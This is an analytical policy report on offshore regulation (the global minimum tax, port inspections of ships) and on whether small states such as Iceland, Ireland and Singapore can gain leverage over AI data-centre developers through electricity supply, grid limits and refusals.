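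American companies pay the US government a minimum tax of 12.6 to 14 per cent on their foreign profits, but it applies to those profits combined, so tax paid in one country can reduce what they owe on untaxed profits in another. *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026) gives the example of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in the first and nothing in the second. A 15 per cent minimum applied country by country would require another $15. Applied to the combined $200, the same rate would require only $10 more, or nothing more if the company had paid $30 in the first country.

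This weakens a haven's reason to keep its own top-up tax. If Bermuda repealed its tax, other governments could still collect top-up tax on a German group's profits there, but not on an American group's. The governments are to review the arrangement by 2029. They have also allowed more tax incentives tied to local spending or production, so a country may still be able to use its tax system to compete for data centres.

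The early results are better than these exceptions might suggest. Using a model, the OECD (2026) estimates that the minimum tax, with the American exemption included, will reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 per cent compared with having no minimum tax. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* provides direct evidence by comparing companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. In 2024, the first year, effective tax rates rose for the larger companies relative to the smaller ones, with no significant sign of lower investment or employment. According to WDEZ, the study estimates the extra revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate tax receipts.

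The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* reports that tax rates rose most for companies whose home country applied the income inclusion rule, and it argues that countries could have done this alone. The result suggests that the home country's rule caused much of the increase. But if a government acts alone, its multinationals have a reason to move their headquarters, and one year of data cannot show how many would have moved without a common minimum.

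### Ships and the ports that inspect them

Every merchant ship sailing abroad needs a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is responsible for its safety and working conditions. Open registries accept ships from owners with no real connection to the country. American shipowners began moving to Panama's flag in the 1920s, partly to escape US labour rules, and Liberia opened its registry in 1948. These two countries and the Marshall Islands, which has about 40,000 people, now register nearly half of the world's fleet by carrying capacity.

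Governments first tried to change the registries themselves. A 1986 United Nations convention would have required flag states to have a share in the ownership or crewing of their ships, but it never came into force because too few countries ratified it.

Port inspections worked better. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, known as port state control. Inspectors board ships in port, check their certificates and condition, and can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. The authorities share their findings and inspect risky ships more often. A ship that is detained repeatedly can be banned from every port in the region.

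A port is part of a state's territory, so inspectors do not need the flag state's permission to inspect a ship there. The main safety conventions also require ports to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than others, so a registry cannot give its customers an advantage in these ports by staying outside the conventions. The Paris group ranks flags on white, grey and black lists according to their detention records. An owner can lose tens of thousands of dollars a day while a ship is detained, so a bad ranking makes a flag harder to sell. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both stayed on the white list and advertise this.

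A country with a large market can also set standards alone. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the United States required double hulls on oil tankers calling at its ports, whatever their flag, and began phasing out older single-hulled ships over 25 years. International rules followed within two years.

The evidence suggests that inspections make ships safer, but it is not conclusive. Pierre Cariou and colleagues studied about 4,000 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that ships tended to have fewer defects at their next inspection. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, since a ship inspected at its worst is likely to look better the next time. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses linked inspections to accident records and estimated that each inspection reduced the risk of a very serious accident by a few per cent. Worldwide losses of large ships fell from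 more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to 26 in 2023, but better navigation, newer ships and stricter construction rules also contributed to the decline.

Port control cannot reach ships that avoid the inspecting states' ports. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil to Asia, many under the flags of little-known registries and some under false flags. They pass close to European coasts, but European inspectors can rarely board them.

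### When a large state can act without the haven's consent

The 1998 project and the 2009 treaties relied on each haven to give up business. FATCA, the minimum tax and port inspections instead apply to the haven's customers, who need something that a large state controls. A bank needs American income, a multinational has a parent company in some country, and a shipowner needs to unload in Rotterdam. The customer will comply whenever losing access would cost it more than using the haven saves it, whatever the haven's government wants.

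This approach also avoids much of the last-haven problem. If a rule applies to a German company's profits on every island, the last island to hold out has no extra advantage to offer. Customers can still escape the large state's reach, as American companies did by moving their headquarters to Ireland and Bermuda, and as the tankers do by avoiding European ports. A home-state rule is therefore stronger when combined with a market-access rule.

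The large state must also be able to find out what the customer is doing. Banks already had the account records that FATCA required, and inspectors can examine a ship's engine. Under the treaties of 2009, by contrast, tax authorities had to know most of the information they wanted before they could request it.

Large states have often been a bigger obstacle to these restrictions than small ones. The United States weakened the OECD's project in 2001, stayed out of the automatic exchange of tax information, and won an exemption from the minimum tax that no small haven could have obtained.

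Frontier AI looks well suited to this approach in one respect, because the leading developers are based in large states. The US government could require an American company to follow safety rules at a data centre in Abu Dhabi without asking the UAE to pass any law. Conditions on market access cover fewer cases. The European Union can examine a model that a company wants to sell to Europeans, much as a port inspects a ship. But rules that apply only at the point of sale would miss a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own use, as well as weights copied by thieves. The developer's home state, or the country that hosts the chips, would have to act earlier in both cases.

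## What cheap electricity is worth: Iceland and other remote sites

A country that hosts AI chips can attach conditions to their use only if developers have a reason to build there. For a remote country, that reason is usually cheap electricity, and its value can be roughly estimated.

### One gigawatt at three cents less

A site that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If the host country sells power for three US cents per kilowatt-hour less than the next best country, the developer saves about $263 million a year.

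If the price gap lasts twelve years and the developer discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the saving before tax is worth about $1.8 billion on the day the site opens, which can be compared with one-off costs. The Carnegie model, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, gives nearly the same answer. It uses an American price of 7.5 cents, and doubling that price costs a 100-megawatt site $441 million, which implies about $176 million for three cents. The table multiplies the model's figures by ten, which makes this about $1.76 billion and assumes that costs and revenues grow in proportion to the site.

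| For a one-gigawatt site | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Building and equipping it | 34.6 to 39.5 |
| Power three cents cheaper, over its life | 1.8 |
| A cool climate instead of a hot one | 0.6 |
| Opening three months earlier | 1.8 |
| Opening a year earlier | 5.4 |

The construction cost is an October 2026 estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, reported in 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). It ranges from about $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion for a 1 GW data center, depending on the chips. In June, Bernstein had estimated about $47 billion with Nvidia's newest chips, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. That estimate fell largely because Bernstein revised its figures for memory and storage. The revision was more than four times what twelve years of cheap power would save.

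A three-cent discount therefore makes up for about three months' delay, and construction times vary by much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

Full load all year is a generous assumption. Epoch AI models a site whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt. It assumes that the equipment draws 71 per cent of this on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to that, so the site uses 7.1 TWh a year. At the model's American price of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power bill is about $590 million, or 7 per cent of an annual cost of $8.5 billion. A three-cent discount would cut that cost by 2.5 per cent. The assumed life of the chips matters far more. If they last three years instead of seven, the annual cost rises from $7 billion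 to $13 billion.

These comparisons depend on AI computing staying very profitable. If competition pushed down the price of computing, a month's delay would cost less and the power bill would be a bigger share of revenue. Cheap power would then matter more than it does today.

### How much power Iceland has

Iceland makes virtually all its electricity from rivers and geothermal heat. Blöchliger's *Powering the electricity sector in the face of climate change* puts demand at around 20 TWh a year, about 80 per cent of it under long-term contracts with large industrial users. State-owned Landsvirkjun generates 71 per cent of the supply. The biggest customers are three aluminium smelters. Wikipedia's *Electricity sector in Iceland* gives the aluminium industry's share as up to 70 per cent in 2013, and it is probably a little lower now.

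| | TWh a year |
|---|---|
| Iceland's total consumption | about 20 |
| Large industry on long-term contracts | about 16 |
| Households, small firms and others | about 4 |
| All data centres in Iceland (70 megawatts) | 0.6 |
| Growth the regulator expects by 2050 | about 7 |
| One frontier site at full load | 8.8 |

One frontier site would need 44 per cent of Iceland's electricity supply, or 35 per cent at the lower load that Epoch AI assumes. Closing the largest smelter, Alcoa's in the east, would free only about 5 TWh. Much of that power would have to be used in the east, because the grid cannot carry all the region's output to the populous south-west.

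Blöchliger describes Iceland's electricity system as being at full capacity until new power stations open around 2028. Thomas (2026), in *Who gets the megawatts when capacity is tight?*, reports that demand is still growing faster than companies can build. A new power station may need some 20 permits from about a dozen agencies, which tend to work one after another. Municipalities can delay a project and have little reason to hurry, since most of the profit goes to the central government. Over 60 per cent of Icelanders support new power projects in opinion polls, but a single landowner or environmental group can appeal against a project.

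A very large customer would also be hard to serve safely on this grid. If a fault disconnected a one-gigawatt site, the island would lose more than 40 per cent of its load at once. The generators would speed up, and protective equipment would start shutting down power stations. The continental European grid can absorb a loss that large because it is more than a hundred times larger, but Iceland has no power cable to another country. Landsnet, which runs the Icelandic grid, says its system must withstand shocks "without external support".

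### Prices, cold air and cables

Most of Landsvirkjun's contracts are confidential, but it publishes its total sales. In 2025 it sold 13.9 TWh and took in $607.5 million, including some income from other sources, which comes to an average of 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is about three cents below the Carnegie figure for the United States, so the discount in the calculation above is realistic. A new data centre would probably not get the full discount, though, because the average depends heavily on old smelter contracts, some of which tie the price of power to the price of aluminium. When aluminium became more expensive in 2026, Landsvirkjun's second-quarter revenue from energy sales rose by 19 per cent, according to *Higher revenue and solid performance in the second quarter* (2026).

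Iceland's climate also lowers costs. On the Carnegie figures, a cool climate is worth about as much as another cent off the price of power. fDi Intelligence's *Playing it cool pays off for Iceland* describes a data centre near Keflavík that was cooled by outside air let in through a screen. The newest AI chips need liquid cooling, but cold air still makes it cheaper to get rid of the heat.

Iceland's newest data cable, IRIS, runs roughly 1,700 kilometres to Galway in Ireland. The distance adds at least 17 milliseconds to a round trip, too little to hinder training or most written answers. In 2023 the Icelandic operator atNorth offered to relieve Ireland's crowded grid. Its director of site selection suggested in The Irish Times' *You need to offset some of your capacity* (2023) that companies move any computing they did not need nearby.

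### What companies have built there

IceNews' *Icelandic energy to be used for data centres* (2007) reported that the power company Landsvirkjun, after decades of selling mainly to smelters, would focus new sales on server farms and the production of silicon for solar panels. About fifteen years later, DCD's *Time for an Icelandic power play* estimated the country's data-centre capacity at around 60 megawatts, roughly a third of what Landsvirkjun had hoped for.

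In June 2026, Landsvirkjun (2026) put the load of Iceland's data centres at around 70 megawatts, or 3.5 per cent of national consumption. That is about 7 per cent of the power that one frontier site would need. Landsvirkjun had just agreed to sell another 12 megawatts to the operator Borealis, which is fitting out its site at Blönduós for liquid-cooled Nvidia chips. An earlier deal raised the supply to atNorth's site in Akureyri from 5 to 12 megawatts for five years, also mostly for AI.

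The customers have mostly been ordinary businesses. BMW and Colt Telecom rented space from Verne Global, and the browser company Opera uses atNorth. The closest link to frontier AI is probably Crusoe, an American company that builds and rents out AI data centres. It has a 24-megawatt contract with atNorth, according to Enki AI's *Geothermal Data Centers, at North’s 24 MW Crusoe Deal*. That much power is enough to serve many users or train a small model, but far too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

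A bigger project may follow at Bakki, on the north coast. Iceland Review's *ISK 120 Billion Data Centre Planned for Bakki Near Húsavík* (2026) reports a plan to invest more than 120 billion krónur, roughly $1 billion, though zoning was still under way in September. Sigurbjörnsdóttir (2026), in *Byggja eitt stærsta gagnaver Íslands á Bakka*, says an American technology giant might become the customer. At Bernstein's October prices, $1 billion would pay for less than 30 megawatts including chips, or perhaps about 65 if the customer supplies the chips and the money covers only the building, cooling and electrical equipment. Either way, one of Iceland's largest data centres would be well under a tenth the size of a frontier site.

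Icelanders also disagree about who profits from data centres. atNorth, a data-centre company that began in Iceland and has since expanded across the Nordic countries, has sold for $4 billion, and Underwood (2026) asks in *Selling Iceland by the Megawatt* what the country gets in return. If Iceland's data centres pay the average price charged by Landsvirkjun, the national power company, it receives about $27 million a year from all of them combined.

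### How Iceland turned away cryptocurrency miners

For years, many of the computers in Iceland's data centres mined cryptocurrency. A mining machine makes an enormous number of guesses at a numerical puzzle and earns new coins when it finds an answer. It sends and receives very little data, and most of its running cost is electricity, so miners go wherever power is cheapest. In AI, chips cost far more than power, which helps to explain why Iceland attracted miners well before it attracted much AI.

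Cryptocurrency mining became hard to defend once electricity ran short. Arnarson, the head of Landsvirkjun, explains in *Prioritisation of energy sales* how the company ranks its customers. Households and the switch away from fossil fuels come first. Data centres "(not cryptocurrency mining)", food production and other new industries come next, followed by existing large customers that want to expand. The company would not serve new metal producers for the time being, and it put off exporting power by cable or as synthetic fuel.

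Blöchliger reports that the power companies then declined to renew the miners' contracts in 2024. Miners had also been among the first to lose power during a drought. Landsvirkjun's *Curtailment continues due to abysmal water year* says the cuts began with fish-processing plants and mining data centres, then spread to smelters and eventually to atNorth.

Iceland did this without banning mining. A publicly owned supplier with most of the market let contracts run out and sold the power to other customers. Existing customers kept the terms they had signed, so other investors had little reason to fear that Iceland would not honour its contracts. The power companies were only partly responsible for the change, because AI customers were arriving anyway. In DCD's *Iceland’s AI moment*, atNorth's chief executive said that cryptocurrency had "reduced substantially" and that AI contracts had become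 as large as the mining contracts of seven or eight years earlier.

A power company would find it harder to refuse careless AI developers than to refuse miners. It could write a safety condition into a contract, but it would struggle to check whether the customer met it. Mining machines are specialised and easy to recognise, whereas two AI developers can use identical chips and draw the same power while taking very different precautions. The operator of the data centre may not know what its tenants are running either. Someone would have to inspect the developer's work, which a power company isn't competent to do.

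The refusal also did little to reduce mining worldwide. Bitcoin issues new coins at a nearly fixed rate no matter how many machines compete for them, so when a miner in Iceland switches off, miners elsewhere earn slightly more and have a reason to expand. A frontier developer that Iceland turned away would likewise build in another country.

### Jobs, tax and power in Finland and Trinidad

Governments usually justify data centres by the jobs and tax they bring. Google's site at Hamina, on the Finnish coast, is one of the longest-running tests of that argument. It opened in a former paper mill in 2011 and, after more than a decade of expansion, employs about 400 people, including contractors. That many jobs can help a small town but make little difference to a national economy. Kjartansson (2025), in *Erlend gagnaver sögð skila litlu í þjóðarbúið*, reports a Finnish expert's view that the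 many large data centres foreign companies are planning in Finland will probably bring the country little economic benefit.

Finland long charged large data centres almost no electricity tax, while the ordinary rate was about 2.2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. In 2025 the government announced that it would end the reduced rate, which would cancel most of a three-cent advantage. Companies that have already built in Finland can hardly leave because of the change. A host can often withdraw the discount that attracted a developer, which is one form of the obsolescing bargain.

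Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people, is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 its government signed memorandums of understanding with Hummingbird AI Holdings of Florida and the accounting firm Ernst & Young (Gibbs 2026, *Trinidad and Tobago signs agreements with US companies*). According to GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*, the announcement included a promise of more than 5,000 jobs. Bernstein estimates that even the largest data centres need only eight to ten staff. That seems very low compared with the number employed at Hamina, but at either staffing level most of the 5,000 jobs would have to be in construction or in other businesses.

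Trinidad has natural gas and several undersea data cables, but it generates only about 9 TWh of electricity a year, so a one-gigawatt site would nearly double demand. In the Trinidad Guardian's *Driver questions power supply for proposed data centres* (2026), the former head of the local energy chamber asks whether the country has the generating capacity. Fuel is a smaller problem, since an efficient gas-fired station of that size would burn about 6 per cent of the country's gas output. But gas production has fallen since 2010 and chemical plants are already short of gas, so the station's supply would have to come from them or from gas exporters.

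The project has not yet delivered any jobs or power. The government has promised to examine environmental and technical concerns before construction begins. *About those AI data centres* (2026), a column in the same newspaper, argues that the plans are too preliminary to support either the hopes or the fears about them. Another column there, *Will new data centres go the way of Sandals Tobago?* (2026), complains that the government announced the plans without any sign of a cost-benefit analysis. That criticism seems fair, since a government can insist on terms more easily before it has promised voters thousands of jobs.

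### When a power supply gives leverage

Iceland's cheap electricity and cold air are together worth at most about $2.4 billion to the developer of a one-gigawatt site, or 6 to 7 per cent of what the site costs to build. This limits what Iceland could demand in taxes or safety conditions, even if it had enough electricity to supply the site. A country that could connect the site a year sooner than its rivals could demand more than twice as much, for as long as developers elsewhere had to wait. Speed is one reason the Gulf states have attracted larger projects than Iceland.

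A queue of customers also helps a country impose terms, because if one customer rejects them, the next can take its place. Argus Media reports that data centres have reserved 3.5 gigawatts of grid capacity in Norway and are queuing for another 5.4. Iceland has the same advantage over companies that want 12 megawatts, as it had over the miners. But being refused 12 megawatts would hardly affect a frontier developer.

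Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States because frontier sites are costly to move. If Iceland built enough power stations for such a site, it would have this leverage in a short dispute. A power cut would cost the developer nearly $2 billion a month at the Carnegie model's prices, while Landsvirkjun would lose only about $32 million a month at its present average price.

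Over time the advantage would shift to the developer. Hydroelectric stations last far longer than chips, so the developer could decline to replace its chips and leave Iceland with the debt. Landsvirkjun could protect itself with a long contract that obliged the developer to pay whether or not it used the power, but the developer would want the other terms fixed for just as long, making it hard to add safety conditions later. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) finds that a grid's existing customers generally lose at first when data centres arrive. In the paper's model, these customers recover only if the newcomers pay for their own generating capacity and do not have too much bargaining power. This developer would probably have a great deal of bargaining power, because it would buy close to a third of Iceland's electricity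 even after the new stations opened.

The size of the grid matters more here than the price of power. Norway generates about 150 TWh a year, so a one-gigawatt site would take about 6 per cent of its output. If the developer left, Norway could sell the power to other industries or export it through its cables to Britain, Germany and Denmark. Iceland would have few other buyers for so much electricity, and once its reservoirs were full, the excess water would bypass the turbines.

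## Refusing or rationing data centres: Ireland and Singapore

Ireland and Singapore are better tests than Iceland of whether a small state's refusal reduces the world's computing or only moves it. Iceland turned away cryptocurrency miners, who could easily go elsewhere, while Ireland and Singapore have refused much larger customers, including Amazon and Microsoft.

### How Ireland ran short of grid

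Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, has measured data centres' electricity use since 2015.

| Year | Data centres' use (TWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of national consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | | 5% |
| 2016 | 1.5 | 20% | 6% |
| 2017 | 1.8 | 19% | 7% |
| 2018 | 2.2 | 24% | 8% |
| 2019 | 2.5 | 14% | 9% |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4.0 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.3 | 31% | 18% |
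| 2023 | 6.3 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 7.0 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.7 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres, most of them around Dublin, account for more than three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity consumption over the decade. The *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) from EirGrid, the national grid operator, explains that power lines built into the city in the 1970s and 1980s had spare capacity, which the data centres have largely used up. EirGrid also has trouble keeping the system stable. Some data centres have cut their demand abruptly when the voltage fluctuated, which disturbs the supply for everyone on an island where demand peaks at about 7.5 gigawatts.

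In November 2021 Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider the data centre's location, whether it could generate its own power and whether it would cut consumption on request. The CRU had said a moratorium was not appropriate, but the law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* calls the result a de facto moratorium. According to Business Post's *New Dublin data centres barred from connecting to national grid*, EirGrid told the industry not to expect new connection agreements around Dublin before 2028.

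Consumption nevertheless almost doubled between 2021 and 2025, because companies that already had contracts kept opening data centres and filling them. EirGrid has contracts for about 2 gigawatts, while data centres drew an average of 0.87 gigawatts in 2025. But the annual increase fell from 1.3 TWh in 2022 to 0.7 TWh in 2025. The limits probably contributed, since projects refused in 2022 would have begun to open about two years later.

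### Bring your own power station

The CRU replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) sets out what a data centre of 10 megawatts or more now needs:

- **Generation.** New power plants or batteries on site or nearby must be able to cover its full demand, and they must sell into the wholesale market.
- **Renewables.** Within six years of switching on, it must match at least 80 per cent of its annual consumption with new renewable electricity generated in Ireland.
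- **Continued compliance.** If the power plant fails or its owner withdraws, the data centre needs a credible plan to replace it at once. Otherwise EirGrid can reduce its supply or disconnect it.

EirGrid expects to take seven and a half months to make an offer if the power plants already have theirs, and up to 18 months if everyone applies together.

The first condition, that a data centre must bring a generator, was meant to let projects go ahead, but around Dublin it blocks them. The grid there cannot take another generator until EirGrid has reinforced it. When a fault occurs, nearby generators feed current into it, and in Dublin this current is already close to what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid therefore considers the region "fully constrained". It thinks Galway, Limerick and Cork could together take 150 to 300 megawatts, mostly from the mid-2030s. Developers have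 expressed interest in another 6 gigawatts.

Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, objected that on-site power plants "can double the cost" of a data centre (The Irish Times, *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market*, 2025). That may be true of an ordinary data centre if the cost excludes the computers, but the estimate is much too high for an AI site. A gas-fired plant costs around $2.5 billion per gigawatt at recent prices, well under a tenth of what Bernstein estimates for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The wait matters more, since on the Carnegie figures a year's delay would cost such a site about twice as much as the plant.

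### What was cancelled, delayed or moved

The clearest reported case of displacement dates from 2022. Engadget's *Microsoft and Amazon reportedly halt plans to build data centers in Ireland*, citing The Times, reported that one Amazon site and two Microsoft sites could not get grid connections, putting a €2 billion expansion on hold. An unnamed source said Amazon was building in London instead, and Microsoft was considering London, Frankfurt and Madrid. EirGrid confirmed that many applicants had decided not to go ahead.

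Other developers stayed in Ireland but left Dublin. Business Post's *Dublin ban sees 21 new data centres planned outside city* describes the start of this shift, which the new rules have continued. Property consultancy JLL's *EMEA data centre mid-year 2026 report* (2026) finds that the rules are "redirecting capital rather than releasing it", with developers looking at regional sites.

Some of the demand has moved from the electricity grid to the gas network. The CRU calculated that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The regulator warned that enough gas would be hard to find in extreme cold.

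Planning disputes have mostly caused delay. A project near Ennis in County Clare won approval in 2024, but its opponents kept it in the courts until October 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis*, 2026). In Naas, residents opposing a Microsoft campus lost at the county council in September and promised to keep fighting (Dalton, *Naas residents plan to fight data centre plan at 'every step'*, 2026). South Dublin's council rejected a Google data centre in 2024, and Google appealed (ABC News, *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs*).

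The shortage of power has also stopped projects other than data centres. The Irish Times' *Amazon scraps plan for Dublin plant and hundreds of jobs* (2025) reports that Amazon dropped plans for a plant to recycle servers because it could not get a power connection in time.

Dublin's limits did not stop data centre capacity in Europe from expanding quickly. Data Centre Review's *EMEA data centre vacancy hits record low as AI demand outpaces supply* (2026) cites figures from JLL, a property consultancy, showing that capacity in the five main markets (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) doubled from 1.8 gigawatts in 2019 to 3.6 in 2025, with Frankfurt and London gaining from shortages elsewhere. Dublin accounted for 11.4 of the 194 megawatts added in the first half of 2026. CBRE (2026), another property consultancy, found that supply in the other four cities had grown by 18.9 per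 cent in a year. These totals do not show how much construction moved away from Dublin, because London and Frankfurt would have grown a good deal even without its limits.

### The protests of November 2026

Many Irish campaigners think the present rules are too lenient. On 7 November 2026, about 2,000 people marched through Dublin to demand a moratorium on new data centres, according to a statement by Friends of the Earth Ireland, one of the groups involved (Westmeath Examiner, *March in Dublin to demand immediate moratorium on new data centres*, 2026). They also wanted firm limits on the expansion of existing sites (Conlon, *Thousands march in Dublin calling for a moratorium on data centres*, 2026). They objected to data centres' effects on electricity bills, security of supply and climate targets. Research commissioned by campaigners estimated that data centres had added €715 million to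 household bills from 2015 to 2023, or roughly €40 a year per household.

When the Irish parliament debated a moratorium in June, the energy minister argued that data centres were good for the country (Matthews, *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland*, 2026). Data centres will account for about 35 per cent of electricity demand by 2035, according to projections given to a parliamentary committee in September (The Irish Times, *New data centres designed for AI*, 2026).

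The courts may change the policy first. Three environmental groups are suing the CRU over the December 2025 rules, which they say would lock Ireland into burning gas for years (Friends of the Earth Ireland, *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision*, 2026). At the High Court in November, the regulator's lawyers replied that its main role is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). EirGrid warns that companies applying while the case is pending do so at their own risk.

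### Singapore's pause and its quotas

Singapore has less room than Ireland for data centres. It generates about 95 per cent of its electricity from imported gas, and data centres used about 7 per cent of its electricity in 2020. A one-gigawatt frontier site at full load would need about another 15 per cent. In 2019 the government stopped releasing state land for data centres and approving new ones on existing sites.

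Singapore only partly reopened the market when it ended its pause on new data centres in January 2022. It invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity, and judged them on energy efficiency and what they would bring to the economy. More than 20 applied. In July 2023 the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants, namely Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition for at least 200 megawatts. Applicants in the second round had to get at least half their power from approved green sources.

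The pause did not stop growth in Singapore either, because companies kept completing projects approved earlier. Meanwhile, a much newer data centre industry was growing in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, and on Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometres to the south.

| Operating capacity (megawatts) | Around 2021 | Around 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,000 | 1,400 |
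| Johor | 10 | 500 |
| Batam | almost none | a few tens |

These are round numbers because market researchers count capacity differently. Developers have also announced more than 5 gigawatts in Johor and a few hundred megawatts in Batam, though some of that may never open.

### What Johor would have built anyway

There is good evidence that some of Singapore's demand moved across the strait to Johor. The distance adds only about half a millisecond to data's round trip, so a bank in Singapore can use a data centre in Johor almost as if it were in the city. All four winners of Singapore's 2023 competition have also built data centres or bought land in Johor.

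In the five years or so before 2022, Singapore's government approved 14 data centres on state industrial land, with a total capacity of 768 megawatts, or about 150 megawatts a year. At that rate, it would have approved about 900 megawatts from 2020 to 2025, but it awarded 80. The shortfall is larger than all the data centre capacity operating in Johor in 2025, so displacement from Singapore could in principle explain all of Johor's.

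Singapore's limits cannot explain the 5 gigawatts planned in Johor, which equal more than 30 years of approvals at Singapore's old rate. Most of Johor's growth came after Singapore's pause ended, during the AI boom and after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and data centres have also multiplied around Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok, which are much too far from Singapore to serve as extensions of it. Singapore's limits probably account for much of the first few hundred megawatts in Johor and help to explain why the industry settled there. Johor would very likely have attracted a large part of the rest without them.

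Batam is also close to Singapore and has cheap land, but its data centre industry has grown far less. When a country refuses data centres, computing moves only to places that can supply power and connections quickly.

### How little of this was frontier training

Ireland's restrictions began a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the first projects they stopped were mainly for ordinary cloud services such as storage, office software and video. Ireland's data centres together used 7.7 TWh in 2025, less than a single one-gigawatt site would use in a year at full load. Singapore's 80 megawatts, divided among four companies, could not support a frontier training run.

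Johor has more AI computing, including sites built for Nvidia's newest chips, and Chinese companies rent some of it. But its 500 megawatts in 2025 were spread over many sites and rival operators, most of which also had cloud customers. Operators seldom disclose what their tenants run, so outsiders can't reliably estimate how much of the capacity is used for training. These refusals probably had almost no effect on frontier training before 2025, though Johor could matter more as its larger sites open.

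The Irish rules and the Singaporean competitions concern power, land, emissions and economic benefit. Neither country designed them to make AI safer, and they do not distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. Singapore could add a safety requirement fairly easily, since officials already compare applicants and reject most of them, but a frontier developer would hardly change its training practices for 20 megawatts of capacity.

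### When a refusal slows computing

How much computing a refusal prevents depends on how much developers never rebuild elsewhere and how late they build the rest. Let K be the capacity refused, f the share never rebuilt, d the delay in years for the remainder and H the number of years considered. Then:

computing lost = K × [f × H + (1 − f) × d]

Take 500 megawatts over five years, which would have provided 2,500 megawatt-years of computing. The values of f and d below are only illustrative.

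| Situation | Never rebuilt | Delay for the rest | Megawatt-years lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sites are ready | 10% | 6 months | 475 | 19% |
| Other sites have long queues | 10% | 2 years | 1,150 | 46% |
| Long queues, and other states refuse too | 50% | 2 years | 1,750 | 70% |

A long queue for grid connections elsewhere can more than double the effect of refusing data centres, even if developers eventually build nearly all of the refused capacity there. Such queues are common. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes that a data centre usually takes one to two years to build, while the grid takes much longer to expand.

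The formula assumes the chips must wait for a building. If chips are scarcer than powered sites, their owner will install them in another data centre and the world loses no computing. Developers have faced both shortages. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was no longer a lack of chips but a lack of places to plug them in. As long as powered sites are scarcer than chips, refusing a site slows AI more than it would in a chip shortage.

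Joint action by several states would help, but a few small states are not enough. The Netherlands restricted very large data centres in 2022, while Ireland was limiting connections and Singapore was still approving very little. The three governments did not coordinate, and capacity in the main European markets still doubled. A coordinated refusal would also face the same last-haven problem as the campaigns against tax havens. But the places that receive displaced projects may run short of resources themselves. Johor has begun rejecting applications, and in 2025 it stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water.

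### Growing opposition in the United States

American voters may do more than any small state to make data centre sites scarce. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months of 2026, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed. *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56 per cent of respondents called data centres and AI crucial to their vote for Congress.

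Polls do not show how much construction this opposition prevents. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents blocked only $18 billion of that and delayed the rest. Some developers can also move to another county, as they moved from Dublin to the rest of Ireland.

Still, delays in the United States would make a refusal elsewhere more costly to developers and strengthen the bargaining position of any country willing to build. If local opposition held up a 100-megawatt American site for a year, the UAE's advantage in the Carnegie model would grow from about $350 million to nearly $900 million, and the UAE could demand much more before the developer preferred to wait.

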